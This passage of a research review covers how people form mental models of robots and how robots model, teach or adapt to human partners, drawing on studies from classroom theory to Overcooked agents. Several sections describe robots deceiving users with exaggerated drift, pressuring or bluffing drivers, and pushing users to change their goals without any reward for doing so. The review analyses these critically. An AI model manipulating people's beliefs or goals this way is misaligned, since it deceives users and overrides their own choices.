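Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on teaching between people and robots. None followed this sequence, and many of the methods went straight to fusion. Booth says in MIT's article that researchers rarely show people a robot's mistakes, although people need to see both what a robot can do and what it can't.

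Contrast may matter even when nobody is trying to teach a rule. Booth and colleagues give the example of a worker who shares a bench with a robot arm. If a demonstration shows only the limits of the arm's reach, the worker learns to stay outside them, even though the arm seldom reaches that far in normal work. Seeing how the arm's movements vary would let the worker safely use more of the bench.

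The evidence for this theory comes mostly from classrooms. For instance, students who practised on more varied geometry problems needed less mental effort and did better on new problems. The review includno robot experiments, and at the time Booth still planned to rebuild some of the earlier studies to see whether the theory improved them. The cup example shows why contrast should help, but not that people learn best from all four steps in that order. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that designers must still work out which aspects matter, which is easy for cups but hard for a learned policy that may depend on thousands of measurements.

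### Borrowing from something familiar

According to analogical transfer theory, a person who meets a robot for the first time looks for something familiar that resembles it, matches the parts of the two, and applies what they know about the familiar thing to the robot. Booth and colleagues call the familiar thing the base and the new one the target.

When people predict a machine's behavior by comparing it to the wrong thing, they make confident errors. Pedestrians expect a delivery robot that looks like a car to turn like one, but some of these robots have wheels that let them slide sideways. Similarly, people may expect a robot arm shaped like a human arm to move like one. A designer can change the robot's shape or movement, or suggest a better comparison. Suggesting a comparison can help because people are poor at recalling useful ones by themselves.

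The theory also explains why some displays make robots easier to compare. Amitai and Amir wanted to help people choose between two policies. Earlier methods picked interesting moments for each policy separately and played the clips side by side. The clips could show different situations, which made their differences hard to interpret. Amitai and Amir ran both policies from the same situation and showed the moments where the policies chose different actions. In the cup example, this would mean giving two robots the same large red cup and watching what each one does.

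A person may use analogy, contrast and goal inference together. An analogy suggests which rules to consider, and contrasts eliminate some of them. Inferring the robot's goal can then help the person predict behavior that the remaining rules don't cover. If the robot collects small red cups because they belong to a child's tea set, it will probably collect the small red saucers too, which a rule about cups would not predict.

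### Robots as characters

People greet robots, thank them and apologise to them, while knowing that they are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by comparing robots with puppets. They propose that people see a social robot, meaning one designed to interact with people, in three ways:

- as a machine made of metal, plastic and sensors
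- as a depiction, in which some parts of the machine represent parts of a character
- as the character itself, whom people imagine to be present.

People can switch within seconds between viewing a robot as a machine and as a character. When Honda's humanoid robot Asimo kicks a ball to a person, they can see a motor moving a plastic foot or a small humanlike fellow kicking the ball. If a robot stops, they may wonder whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died.

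Clark and Fischer describe a robot called Smooth that offered water to three Danish adults. After one of them, whom they call Beth, took a glass, the robot said "Cheers!" in English. She raised her glass and answered in English, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. Then she turned her head and talked to her friends in Danish, still looking at the robot, which would have been rude in front of a person. Her friends never spoke to it.

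Fischer calls people who play along with a robot "players" and those who won't "non-players". When Aibo, a robot dog, greeted people who were about to guide it along a route, some returned the greeting and others began with an instruction such as "Go straight." The players were more likely to use complete sentences and call the robot "he" or "she". A robot could therefore treat a returned greeting as evidence of how the person will talk to it next.

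The account also explains some answers that look contradictory. Kahn and colleagues (2012) let 90 children and teenagers spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then interviewed them. Sixty per cent said Robovie had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. These participants did not contradict themselves if "Robovie" means the character in one question and the machine in the other. But some may have believed that a machine can have feelings. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% would not commit to yes or no.

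### Objections to the depiction account

The journal published the proposal with commentaries, many of which argued that people treat robots as real social agents. Orgs and Cross, for example, argued that the robot Smooth was not posing as an agent, because it really did hand somebody a drink. Clark and Fischer replied in *On depicting social agents* (2023), where they reserve the term "genuine social agent" for a living being that can interact socially with people. They argue that seeing something as a real agent does not make it one, just as a realistic tree is not a real tree.

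This reply settles how to use a word, but the dispute is about whether people keep the machine and the character apart in their minds, which doesn't depend on what a robot is. Clark and Fischer have a better answer to the related objection that people feel real affection for robots. Audiences cry real tears at films but don't try to get help for the actors. Owners of Aibo wrote online that they cared about it as a pal, yet 75% of their posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

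Petersen and Almor proposed anthropomorphism as a simpler explanation. A driver may beg a car to start, though nobody thinks the car depicts anyone. Ziemke and Thellman made a similar point about a pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen them. Clark and Fischer answer that neither case is a social interaction, because the person and the car don't communicate to coordinate what they do. This reply defends the depiction account by narrowing it. Much of what robots do around people, such as passing them in a doorway, resembles the pedestrian's case. People still need to predict the machine in such cases, and the depiction account explains little about how they do it.

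Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, doubts that people can report accurately on how they construe a robot. Clark and Fischer reply that once people are immersed in a film or a conversation with a robot, they stay immersed without having to reflect on it. That may be true, but if people don't reflect on the process, interviewing them afterwards is a poor way to learn about it.

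Another difficulty is that the account fits almost any response. Someone who greets the robot is engaging with the character, someone who ignores it is a non-player, and someone who does both has switched views. Correctly predicting when people switch would support the account. Wrede, Vollmer and Krach suggested in their commentary that a breakdown makes people notice the physical machine, as a forgotten line makes a theatre audience notice the actor. An experimenter could test this by causing a fault and checking whether people who had been calling the robot "he" began to call it "it".

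### What appearance, speech and failure change

Experimenters have measured people's mental models by asking them what they believe about a robot, asking them to predict its next action, or recording how they behave towards it. These measures don't always agree. For instance, Hoffman and Breazeal built a robot that anticipated people's actions. According to Tabrez and colleagues, it made the joint work feel more fluent to participants but did not make it more efficient.

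A machine's voice can change people's beliefs about what it knows before they have any relevant evidence. In an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), a computer taught people a set of facts in either a male or a female voice. People later said that the male-voiced computer knew more about technology than about romance, and the reverse for the female-voiced one. The experiment measured only beliefs about the computer's knowledge, so it does not show that people would have asked the two computers different questions.

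People also infer what a robot can understand from how it speaks. Fischer (2016) found that the more kinds of grammatically complex instructions a robot gave, the more of them people expected it to understand. This belief about the robot's ability is often false, since a robot can recite a complicated sentence from a script without understanding it. The designer of a robot with poor speech recognition might therefore do better to have it speak in simple sentences.

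In Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), a robot gave people advice while using one or more social cues, such as gaze, gestures and vocal expression. In general, the more cues it used, the more competent people judged it to be and the more often they followed its advice. People may have followed the advice because they thought the robot was competent, but the cues could also have influenced them directly.

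Some studies recorded only behaviour. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010) analysed messages that visitors typed to a robot receptionist at a university. About half the visitors opened with a greeting, and they were also more polite and more likely to make small talk than the rest. They may have thought of the robot as more like a person, or they may be polite to everything.

People respond to some robots' greetings far more often than to others'. In the studies that Clark and Fischer collected, 97% of people responded to Robovie's greeting and offer of a handshake, 78% to Smooth in the lobby of a concert hall, and 40% to a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. The people, places and greetings also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of appearance, such as Robovie's humanlike body.

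Ratings of robots can also depend on how researchers present them. In a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people rated a robot as low in experience, such as hunger and pain, and moderate in agency, such as memory and self-control. Clark and Fischer point out in their reply that participants had read a description of the robot, Kismet, that called it "he" and said it could engage people in natural interaction. The ratings measured beliefs about the character in that description. People who had spent time with Kismet might have rated it differently.

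Sequeira and Gervasio found that people's beliefs about what an agent can do are anchored on their first experiences of it. When the examples of its behaviour they saw had too little variety, people overestimated or underestimated its capabilities, and too much variety confused them. Anchoring is a problem for simple models of how expectations change. If the cleaner estimates the chance of a stop by counting, the estimate is 0.83 whether one failure comes before nine stops or after them. A person who anchors would form different opinions of the robot from the two sequences.

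What people learn from a failure also depends on what they can see of it. Kwon and colleagues noted in an earlier paper that a robot that can't complete a task usually just stops, so an onlooker can't tell what it was trying to do or why it failed. They designed movements that imitate a successful attempt as closely as the robot can. Someone who sees a robot straining to move a heavy box can tell both what it is trying to do and why it can't.

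More recent experiments show why a single measure isn't enough. In Lin and colleagues' 2025 bracing study, the people who braced at almost any odds may have misjudged the robot, or they may have understood the odds and chosen to be cautious. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which. The 2026 Overcooked study by McDonald and Gonzalez also measured players' behaviour but not their predictions, so it doesn't show whether their mental model of the agent changed along with their deliveries.

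### The case against theory of mind

Most of the robots described so far treat a person's behaviour as a clue to something hidden, such as a goal, a belief or a level of trust. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that this approach will limit the social situations that robots can handle. He attributes three assumptions to it, which he illustrates with two people who pass in a hallway, one of whom waves:

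- Meaning travels from the inside out. The person intends to greet, and the wave expresses that intention.
- Understanding the wave is a matter of inference. An observer could do it through a window, without taking part.
- The wave and its context contain all the information the observer needs. A robot that gets it wrong needs better sensors or more data.

Jung draws on conversation analysis, the study of how people make sense of each other turn by turn. In his view, a raised hand has only a potential meaning, which the response helps to settle. It becomes a greeting if you wave back, or a request if you stop and wait. He applies the same idea to "thank you", which people say because a kind act calls for it, whether or not they feel grateful.

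Jung therefore wants robots to learn policies for starting, sustaining and repairing interactions. Every action would also test how the person responds. A robot that isn't sure whether someone wants to pass could edge to one side, watch what they do and adjust. Jung would judge such a robot by how responsive it is and how well it recovers from misunderstandings, not by how accurately it infers a hidden state.

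Jung credits theory of mind with major advances and says it explains some of the situations people find themselves in, but he predicts that work based on it will reach a plateau. The paper contains no experiment to test this prediction.

A defender of explicit models could start with one of Jung's own examples, a self-driving car by Sadigh and colleagues (2016). The car predicts how a driver will respond by assuming that the driver maximises a reward, which the researchers had inferred from recorded driving. It therefore takes part in the interaction using a model of what the driver wants, although Jung praises it for modelling the dynamics of an interaction instead of internal states.

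A robot can also use an explicit model to choose probes, which are actions that help it find out what a person wants. Suppose someone raises a hand at a robot, and the robot considers a greeting and a request to stop equally likely. Driving on gains 1 point if the person is greeting it and loses 4 if they want it to stop, so driving on is worth −1.5 on average, and waiting is worth 0. The robot could also slow down and nod, which loses 0.1 points. The person nods back with probability 0.9 if they are greeting it and 0.1 if they want it to stop. If the person nods back, a greeting has a probability of 0.9 and driving on is worth 0.5, so the robot drives on. Otherwise, it waits. The person nods back half the time, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15, which is better than driving on or waiting without nodding first. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arm did something similar when it moved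 straight ahead before committing to a bottle.

Jung could reply that this calculation assumes what he disputes, namely that the gesture was already a greeting or a request before the robot nodded, and that the designer had listed both possibilities. A modeller can answer part of this objection by letting the person's intention change in response to the nod. The second assumption is harder to defend, because if the person was waving at someone behind the robot and the designer never thought of that, the robot cannot infer it, however much it updates.

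Jung also cites language models, which produce appropriate replies by predicting what comes next, as evidence that social interaction doesn't require inferences about minds. The models' training objective can't establish that claim, because a system that predicts what people say may do so partly by tracking what they believe. Jung himself objects that robots using such models are still uninvolved observers when they interpret behaviour.

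As the road-crossing experiment showed, behaviour cloning can predict people better than a model of their goals when it has recordings of the same task. A goal model is more useful when there are no such recordings, and it also lets the robot check whether it is helping. Without that check, a policy that Jung would count as successful might keep a conversation running smoothly with a person who would rather leave.

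Jung's approach looks strongest for conversational repair. Clark and Fischer quote a woman who told a robot concierge that she needed to powder her nose. The robot didn't recognise the request and asked her to rephrase it, so she asked where the bathroom was. The robot needed no theory of what she had meant, because she knew it had misunderstood and could rephrase. The pilot who misjudges the thruster can't help the robot this way, because the pilot sees nothing to correct. The robot will find the mistake only if it has a model of what the pilot believes.

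## Two ways to respond to a partner who is learning

An assistant like the one Reddy and colleagues built compensates for a pilot's wrong belief about the thruster but doesn't correct it. To correct the belief, the robot needs a model of how the pilot learns, so that it can plan what to show them. Other researchers do without such a model and train an agent with many simulated partners, hoping it will adjust to any new person, whatever that person believes.

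### Learning how a person learns

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) treat the person's internal model as something that changes from moment to moment, like the position of a robot arm. The person chooses each command by noisy rationality, based on their current belief. After they see what happens, an update rule revises that belief. The rule can use everything the person has seen and done so far.

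Earlier robots used an update rule that the designer had picked, such as Bayes' rule. Tian and colleagues wanted to allow for people who learn in other ways, so they trained a neural network (a transformer) to serve as the update rule. The training data are recordings of people operating a robot for the first time. As in Reddy and colleagues' method, the recordings don't contain the beliefs, so the network has to find ones that explain the commands. Training adjusts the network and the starting belief to maximise

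the sum of log P(the person's command, given the situation and their belief at that moment)

where each belief comes from the update rule. If someone's commands lean further and further to the right, for instance, the network can explain this by a growing belief that the arm drifts to the left.

In general this takes far too much computation, because the computer would have to work out a new best plan for the person every time their belief changed. Tian and colleagues therefore assume that the person expects the next position to be a linear function of the present position and the command, and that the person's losses grow with the square of the distance from the goal and the square of the effort. A standard equation from control theory then gives the best command for any belief, and noisily rational commands form a bell curve around it. These assumptions limit the method to simple beliefs,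 such as how strongly an arm responds and how much it drifts.

The robot plans with the learned update rule. Its description of the situation includes the person's belief, and the arm carries out the average of the person's command and the robot's. When the aim is to teach, the robot's reward is

−(error in the person's belief)² − (difference between the executed command and the person's command)²

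so interfering pays only while the person still has something to learn.

Suppose a robot arm drifts 2 cm to the left on every movement and a new user expects no drift. After each movement, the user shifts their estimate a quarter of the way towards the drift they have just seen. The robot can add a push that makes the drift look as large as 4 cm.

| Movement | Drift with the robot's push | Estimate with teaching | Estimate without teaching |
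|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

Without teaching, the user needs eleven movements to estimate the arm's drift to within 0.1 cm. With teaching, they need only three, but the robot gets them there by showing them a drift that differs from the real one. This works only if the user mistakes the robot's push for the arm's own behaviour. Tian and colleagues build that mistake into the model by having the person plan as though the robot contributed nothing.

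### Teaching people to steer an arm

Tian and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users, whose beliefs and update rules they knew. The users steered either a lunar lander or an arm with a faulty motor. Some adjusted their beliefs after every observation, and others only after a large enough surprise. From 50 recordings per task, the method learned update rules that let the robot teach about as well as if it had known the true ones. Users learned significantly faster than they did alone or with random pushes. The robot also stopped interfering once the user's belief was accurate enough, except with the arm user who ignored small surprises. This user never corrected the last bit of error, so the robot kept pushing.

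In the study with real people, participants steered a robot arm around four targets arranged in a diamond by pointing a finger at a webcam. Software added a drift in one of two directions, so the arm behaved like two unfamiliar robots. Twelve people practised without help, and the researchers learned the update rule from recordings of their practice. Ten others then used one robot with teaching and the other without, in random order, for three rounds of about a minute each.

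Since the researchers could not observe beliefs, they measured how far each command was from the best one for the arm's true behaviour. Participants' commands were closer to the best one when the robot taught them (F = 12.943, p = 0.001). As in the example, the robot began by exaggerating the drift. Afterwards, people's paths were closer to the diamond than those of untaught people at the same stage. However, participants did not report performing better (p = 0.689) or understanding the robot better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference.

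The study does not show whether people learned something they could use alone, because the robot kept half of the control in every round. Someone who steers against whatever drift they see will steer harder when the drift is exaggerated, which could bring their commands closer to the best ones without changing what they believe. The study also did not compare the learned plan with a simple rule, such as doubling the drift for the first ten seconds, which might have taught people just as well.

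### Planning around another driver's reaction

A robot can also influence someone in a single encounter, before they have had time to learn anything. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, simulate a car that starts behind another driver and gives ten times as much weight to making progress. It uses the planning method of Sadigh and colleagues' self-driving car, which Dragan also set out in the 2019 talk:

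driver's reaction to a plan = the actions that earn the driver the most, given that plan

car's choice = the plan that earns the car the most, given the driver's reaction to it

If the car treated the other driver's path as fixed, it could only stay behind or go around. Because it predicts how the driver will react to it, its plan can include moving slightly off-centre so that the driver makes room.

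Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a driver who chooses with a β of 1. The driver loses 1 point by braking. By keeping speed, the driver loses 4 points if the car merges and nothing if it stays in its lane. The driver therefore brakes with probability 0.95 if the car merges and 0.27 if it stays in its lane. The car gains 2 points if it merges and the driver brakes, loses 10 if it merges and the driver doesn't brake, and gets 0 if it stays in its lane. A car that predicts the driver's reaction values merging at 1.4 points and merges. A car that assumes the probability of braking will stay at 0.27 values merging at −6.8 points and waits.

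The first car assumes that the driver has seen it, and its calculation is unsafe if that assumption is wrong. If the driver is looking at the radio, the chance of braking is still 0.27, and merging is actually worth −6.8. The car also ignores the one point that braking takes from the driver's score, unless its designer includes that loss in the car's reward. Choudhury and colleagues, who used only simulated drivers, chose a selfish reward because it makes influence necessary for a good result, and they say that real robots should not necessarily behave this way.

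The driver who makes room has reacted to the car but may have learned nothing about it. Tian and colleagues criticise game-theoretic models of interaction for capturing a person's reactions but not changes in what the person believes. The difference matters when the same driver and car meet repeatedly. If the driver discovers that the car always backs off when they hold their speed, they will stop braking, and the car's estimate of 0.95 will be badly wrong.

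### Teaching, pressure and manipulation

Tian and colleagues also simulated users whose goals could change. In one task, the user wanted to put an object in one of three trays but had not noticed that only one had room. The robot knew which one. It was rewarded for getting the object into that tray with little interference, not for changing the user's mind. Even so, a robot that knew how the user learned pushed hard at the start, because a user who has changed their mind needs less help later. A robot that assumed a fixed goal pushed less, kept working against the user and eventually gave up and carried out their commands.

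A robot may therefore influence its user even when its reward does not mention influence. Suppose steering a user away from the full tray takes 1 point of effort in each of ten rounds, while a firm push in the first round takes 4 points and changes the user's goal permanently. The robot will choose the push. It would do the same if it were mistaken about which tray was full, or if its manufacturer preferred one of the trays. Tian and colleagues assume in these simulations that the robot knows best.

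Such influence is most clearly teaching when anyone can check the belief against a true value, such as the size of a drift. The full tray is similar, and Tian and colleagues note that the user's underlying reward may stay the same while only the subgoal changes. Their other example is less clear, because the user likes to move the arm straight towards a cup, but coming down from above gives a more reliable grasp. The robot is correcting a mistake if the user only wants the cup, but overriding a preference if they like the straight path because it keeps the arm in view. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the user's behaviour alone can't settle which it is.

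Another test is whether the person would accept the influence if they knew about it. A learner might well agree to a minute of exaggerated drift, as a student driver might agree to practise on a skid pan. But telling them could weaken the lesson, because they would no longer mistake the robot's push for the arm's own drift. For the tray, the robot could influence the user more openly by shining a light on the one with room. The user would then know the reason to change their mind and could still refuse, so a push is hard to justify if the light works as well.

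Tian and colleagues argue that robots inevitably influence what people learn, because everything a robot does becomes part of the person's experience. This is a good reply to anyone who wants robots to have no influence at all, but a designer can still restrict deliberate influence, where a robot picks an action because it will change someone's goal. For example, the planner could be free to change the user's beliefs about the arm but have to treat the user's goals as fixed. In the tray task, this restriction would produce the robot that gave up, which is a drawback unless the robot can also explain itself.

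The merging car puts pressure on the other driver, much as the table-carrying robot did when it insisted on its own plan. It neither teaches nor deceives the driver, who brakes in the correct belief that the car is coming. Whether the pressure is acceptable depends on what the driver loses and who has the right of way. If the car would have backed off at the last moment, though, it is bluffing, and its influence depends on a false belief.

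### When the update rule is wrong

Suppose the robot in the drift example uses the same teaching plan with someone who learns faster, moving halfway towards each new observation. This user's estimates after each of the four movements are 2.00, 3.00, 2.88 and 2.44. Without teaching, they would have been 1.00, 1.50, 1.75 and 1.88. The user therefore ends with more than three times the error they would have had without teaching.

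The robot could limit the damage by comparing the user's commands with its predictions. After the first movement, the fast learner corrects for a drift of 2 cm, while the robot predicted a correction for 1 cm. If the robot stopped exaggerating at that point, the user's estimate would be exactly right. But real commands are noisy, so the robot may need more than one to detect the difference. Tian and colleagues' network receives the person's commands as input, but they warn that it may fail with people who differ from those in its training data. In the arm study, it learned an average rule from twelve people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds.

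A wrong error model can cause the same kind of harm. Tian and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted user, who might understand a drift but correct too little for it because they don't look far enough ahead. The network can vary only the user's beliefs, so it would infer that they underestimate the drift. The robot would then exaggerate the drift, teaching something false to a user who already had it right.

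### Training with many partners

An agent that trains only with copies of itself tends to settle on conventions that fail with anyone else. In a ring-shaped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, for example, it may always walk clockwise and get stuck when its partner walks the other way. Researchers therefore train agents with a population of simulated partners. The agent needs no theory of what people believe or how they learn, but researchers still make assumptions about how people behave when they choose the partners.

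Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, look for partners that the agent handles badly. A search for the lowest team score would soon find a partner that stands in a corner, from which the agent can learn little. They search instead for high regret:

regret = the partner's score with a copy of itself − the partner's score with the agent

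A partner that scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0. The partners come from a generative model, a network trained on recordings of simulated cooperation to turn a short list of numbers into a way of playing. An adversary chooses the numbers but cannot alter the generative model, so it cannot invent partners that sabotage the game.

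Forty people each played six rounds, with a different agent in every round. In the harder of two kitchens, where players could make soup from onions or tomatoes, teams with the new agent scored 38% more than teams with the best earlier agent. In the other kitchen, the difference was not significant, perhaps because both agents were close to the best possible score.

A home robot would have to cope with new kitchens as well as new people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore vary both in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. First, several partners each learn with copies of themselves in randomly generated kitchens. The final agent then trains in random kitchens with versions of these partners saved early, midway and late in their training, so it meets beginners as well as experts. It also has to predict the next situation, which depends partly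 on what its partner is about to do.

The agent developed a rough model of its partner through this training, although nobody had designed one. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted differently with each. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it more often used the onion to fill the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. With real people, the classifier's estimates loosely followed their self-reported experience. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent tracked general skill more than a partner's specific intentions.

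Seventy-three people played a game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in kitchens that the new agent had never trained in. The new agent earned the highest average score, although four of the other five had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

### Adjusting from recent play

Some agents keep an explicit record of how their current partner has been playing. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) built the Coordination Transformer, which uses a record of the last five episodes. They created 36 simulated partners with hidden preferences, using Yu and colleagues' method, and trained an ideal teammate for each. They then trained the transformer to predict what an ideal teammate would do in a new situation, given several recorded episodes of that teammate with its partner. After training, the network no longer changes.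 With a new partner, the agent starts with an empty record and fills it as they play.

With unfamiliar simulated partners, the agent averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens, compared with 56.3 for the best alternative. Its scores rose over the first 15 episodes. When the researchers suddenly replaced one partner with another, it took one to six episodes to recover. The agent did worse when it kept more than five past episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to outdated information, because the partner's behaviour changes as the agent adapts to it.

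Thirty-six people then played 32 rounds each, eight in a row with each of four agents, in the ring-shaped kitchen.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for adaptivity | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a deliberately varied population | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Behaviour cloning of the ideal teammates | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Trained with partners that have hidden preferences | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

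If people had picked their favourite at random, a given agent would get 18 or more of the 36 votes in about one in a thousand studies, so the preference is real. It is less certain that people preferred the agent because it adapted. Its adaptivity rating was only slightly above the second agent's, and an average over eight rounds can't show whether it improved with each person or started out better. However, nine participants described it in written comments as adapting to them, more than for any other agent.

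A partner may also change strategy mid-game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent for this case. A generative model learns from recordings of simulated players, and an algorithm sorts their strategies into a few types. The agent learns a suitable response to each type. During a game, it uses each type to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the types that yield accurate predictions. It then responds to the type with the most weight.

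The weights follow a method called fixed share, which can be written as Bayes' rule with one extra step. After each update, the method takes a small fraction of every type's weight and divides the total equally among all the types. After the commuter's 100 days on route A, a robot using plain Bayes' rule would need 100 days on route B to change its prediction. Fixed share lets it adapt faster. Suppose there are two habits, each predicting its own route with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.05, and the method takes 2% of each habit's weight a day. The weight of habit B then never falls below 0.01. One day on route B raises it to 0.17 and a second day to 0.78. The drawback is that a single detour now lowers the robot's confidence in habit A from 0.99 to 0.83.

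In simulation, when the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, the new agent adjusted, while a version without the extra step did not and scored less in the second half. The researchers then had 119 people play three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. Teams with the new agent scored significantly more than teams with either of the other two (F = 5.76, p = 0.003). The degrees of freedom suggest that this comparison used about 86 people, after the researchers removed inactive ones. Participants also trusted the new agent more than the simpler of the two alternatives. The new agent's main limitation is that it can only adapt to people who play somewhat like the simulated players it learned from.

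### What a few minutes of play can show

| Study | People | Play with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | One round |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | One round of four minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | One game of 200 time steps |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | Eight rounds |

At the speed of the recordings that Laidlaw and Dragan used, 200 time steps would last about half a minute. A game this short is a fair test of how an agent copes with a stranger, which most of these researchers set out to measure, but it shows little about how a person changes over weeks with the same partner. Even Wang and colleagues' study had only eight rounds, about half the 15 episodes over which their agent kept improving with simulated partners.

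Short studies also make agents that accommodate people look better than agents that teach them. Suppose a team normally scores 10 points a round. With a teaching agent, it scores 7 in each of the first five rounds, while the person learns from mistakes, and 11 in every round after that. After eight rounds, the team is 12 points behind its normal total. It catches up in round 20 and is ahead from round 21.

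Training has a similar bias, because the simulated partners in these studies may respond to the agent or switch strategy, but they don't become more skilled through working with it. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by helping its partner improve. If it does much of the work for a weak player, it may get a good score while the player learns little, as may have happened with the Overcooked agent that masked people's improvement.

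To study long-term adaptation, researchers would need to keep the same pairs together for weeks and regularly repeat tests like those for the person packing boxes. Suddenly changing the agent after several weeks would show how fixed people's expectations had become.

### When assumptions save data and when they mislead

Researchers often defend explicit models of people by arguing that they need less data. Choudhury and colleagues measured this in their simulated driving task. One learner used theory of mind. It assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of things like progress, distance from other cars and staying in lane, so it only had to learn the weights. Another treated the driver as a black box and trained a neural network to predict their actions. A third learned what the car should do without predicting the driver.

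When the simulated driver fitted the theory exactly, the theory-of-mind learner needed the least data and earned the most reward. The black box came close, but it needed about a hundred times as much data and had to collect it by driving near people while still learning. When it trained only on existing recordings, it never learned to pass the other car, because its own driving led to situations missing from the recordings. The third learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than the black box and never caught up.

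Choudhury and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in seven ways, without telling the theory-of-mind learner:

| How the driver differed from the theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Could not see into the blind spot, disliked having cars there, or swerved away early (three separate changes) | Theory of mind stayed ahead |
| Could turn and accelerate only half as hard | Both earned less, but theory of mind stayed ahead |
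| Had a different sense of how close a car was, depending on its direction | The black box overtook after about 900 samples |
| Planned one step ahead instead of five | The black box overtook after about 500 samples |
| Drove slowly and stopped dead when a car came up close behind | The black box was far better |

The first three changes did little harm because, in this task, the car was almost never in the driver's blind spot and both cars started in the same lane. A wrong assumption about blind spots could matter much more in a task where cars travel side by side.

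With the short-sighted driver, the theory-of-mind learner was safer early on but was later limited by its wrong assumption about the driver. After about 250 samples, it had settled on changing lanes completely to get past. More data did not improve it, because no set of weights could make its model of the driver short-sighted. The black box was still hitting the other car at that stage, but by 2,500 samples it had learned that this driver would give way. The theory-of-mind learner also transferred better. After both learners had trained with the original driver, it did better than the black box with every altered one.

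The crossover points of 500 and 900 samples apply only to this simulation, which had one task, one version of theory of mind, and drivers who didn't learn. When a person changes, old recordings become less useful, so a robot may never collect 500 samples of how that person behaves now. This favours built-in assumptions. The Coordination Transformer instead learns about many kinds of partner in advance and uses its few recent episodes only to work out how to respond to the current one.

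### Conditions that favour each approach

An explicit model of learning is most useful when a person has a specific misunderstanding, the robot has the correct information, and the person will later have to manage without help. This could apply to someone learning to steer an assistive arm, for example. The designer also needs recordings of beginners and a way to test what people have learned, such as a round without assistance.

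Training with varied partners suits tasks that a computer can simulate with little computation and that people can do well in many different ways, so there is no single belief to correct. It is less suitable for tasks like lifting a patient out of bed, where simulated partners may behave nothing like real ones and a few bad early attempts could injure someone. When data are scarce and mistakes are dangerous, it is safer to start from a theory of the person, compare its predictions with a black box's as recordings accumulate, and let the robot switch once the black box predicts new behaviour better. Choudhury and colleagues also suggest hybrids that use assumptions while data are scarce and become more flexible later.

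Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training agents with simulated partners that learn. Such an agent might discover on its own that teaching improves its performance. It might equally learn to change people's goals for the same reason, as the robot with the trays did. The agent would have no separate variable for the person's goals, so its designers could not simply set the planner to treat those goals as fixed.
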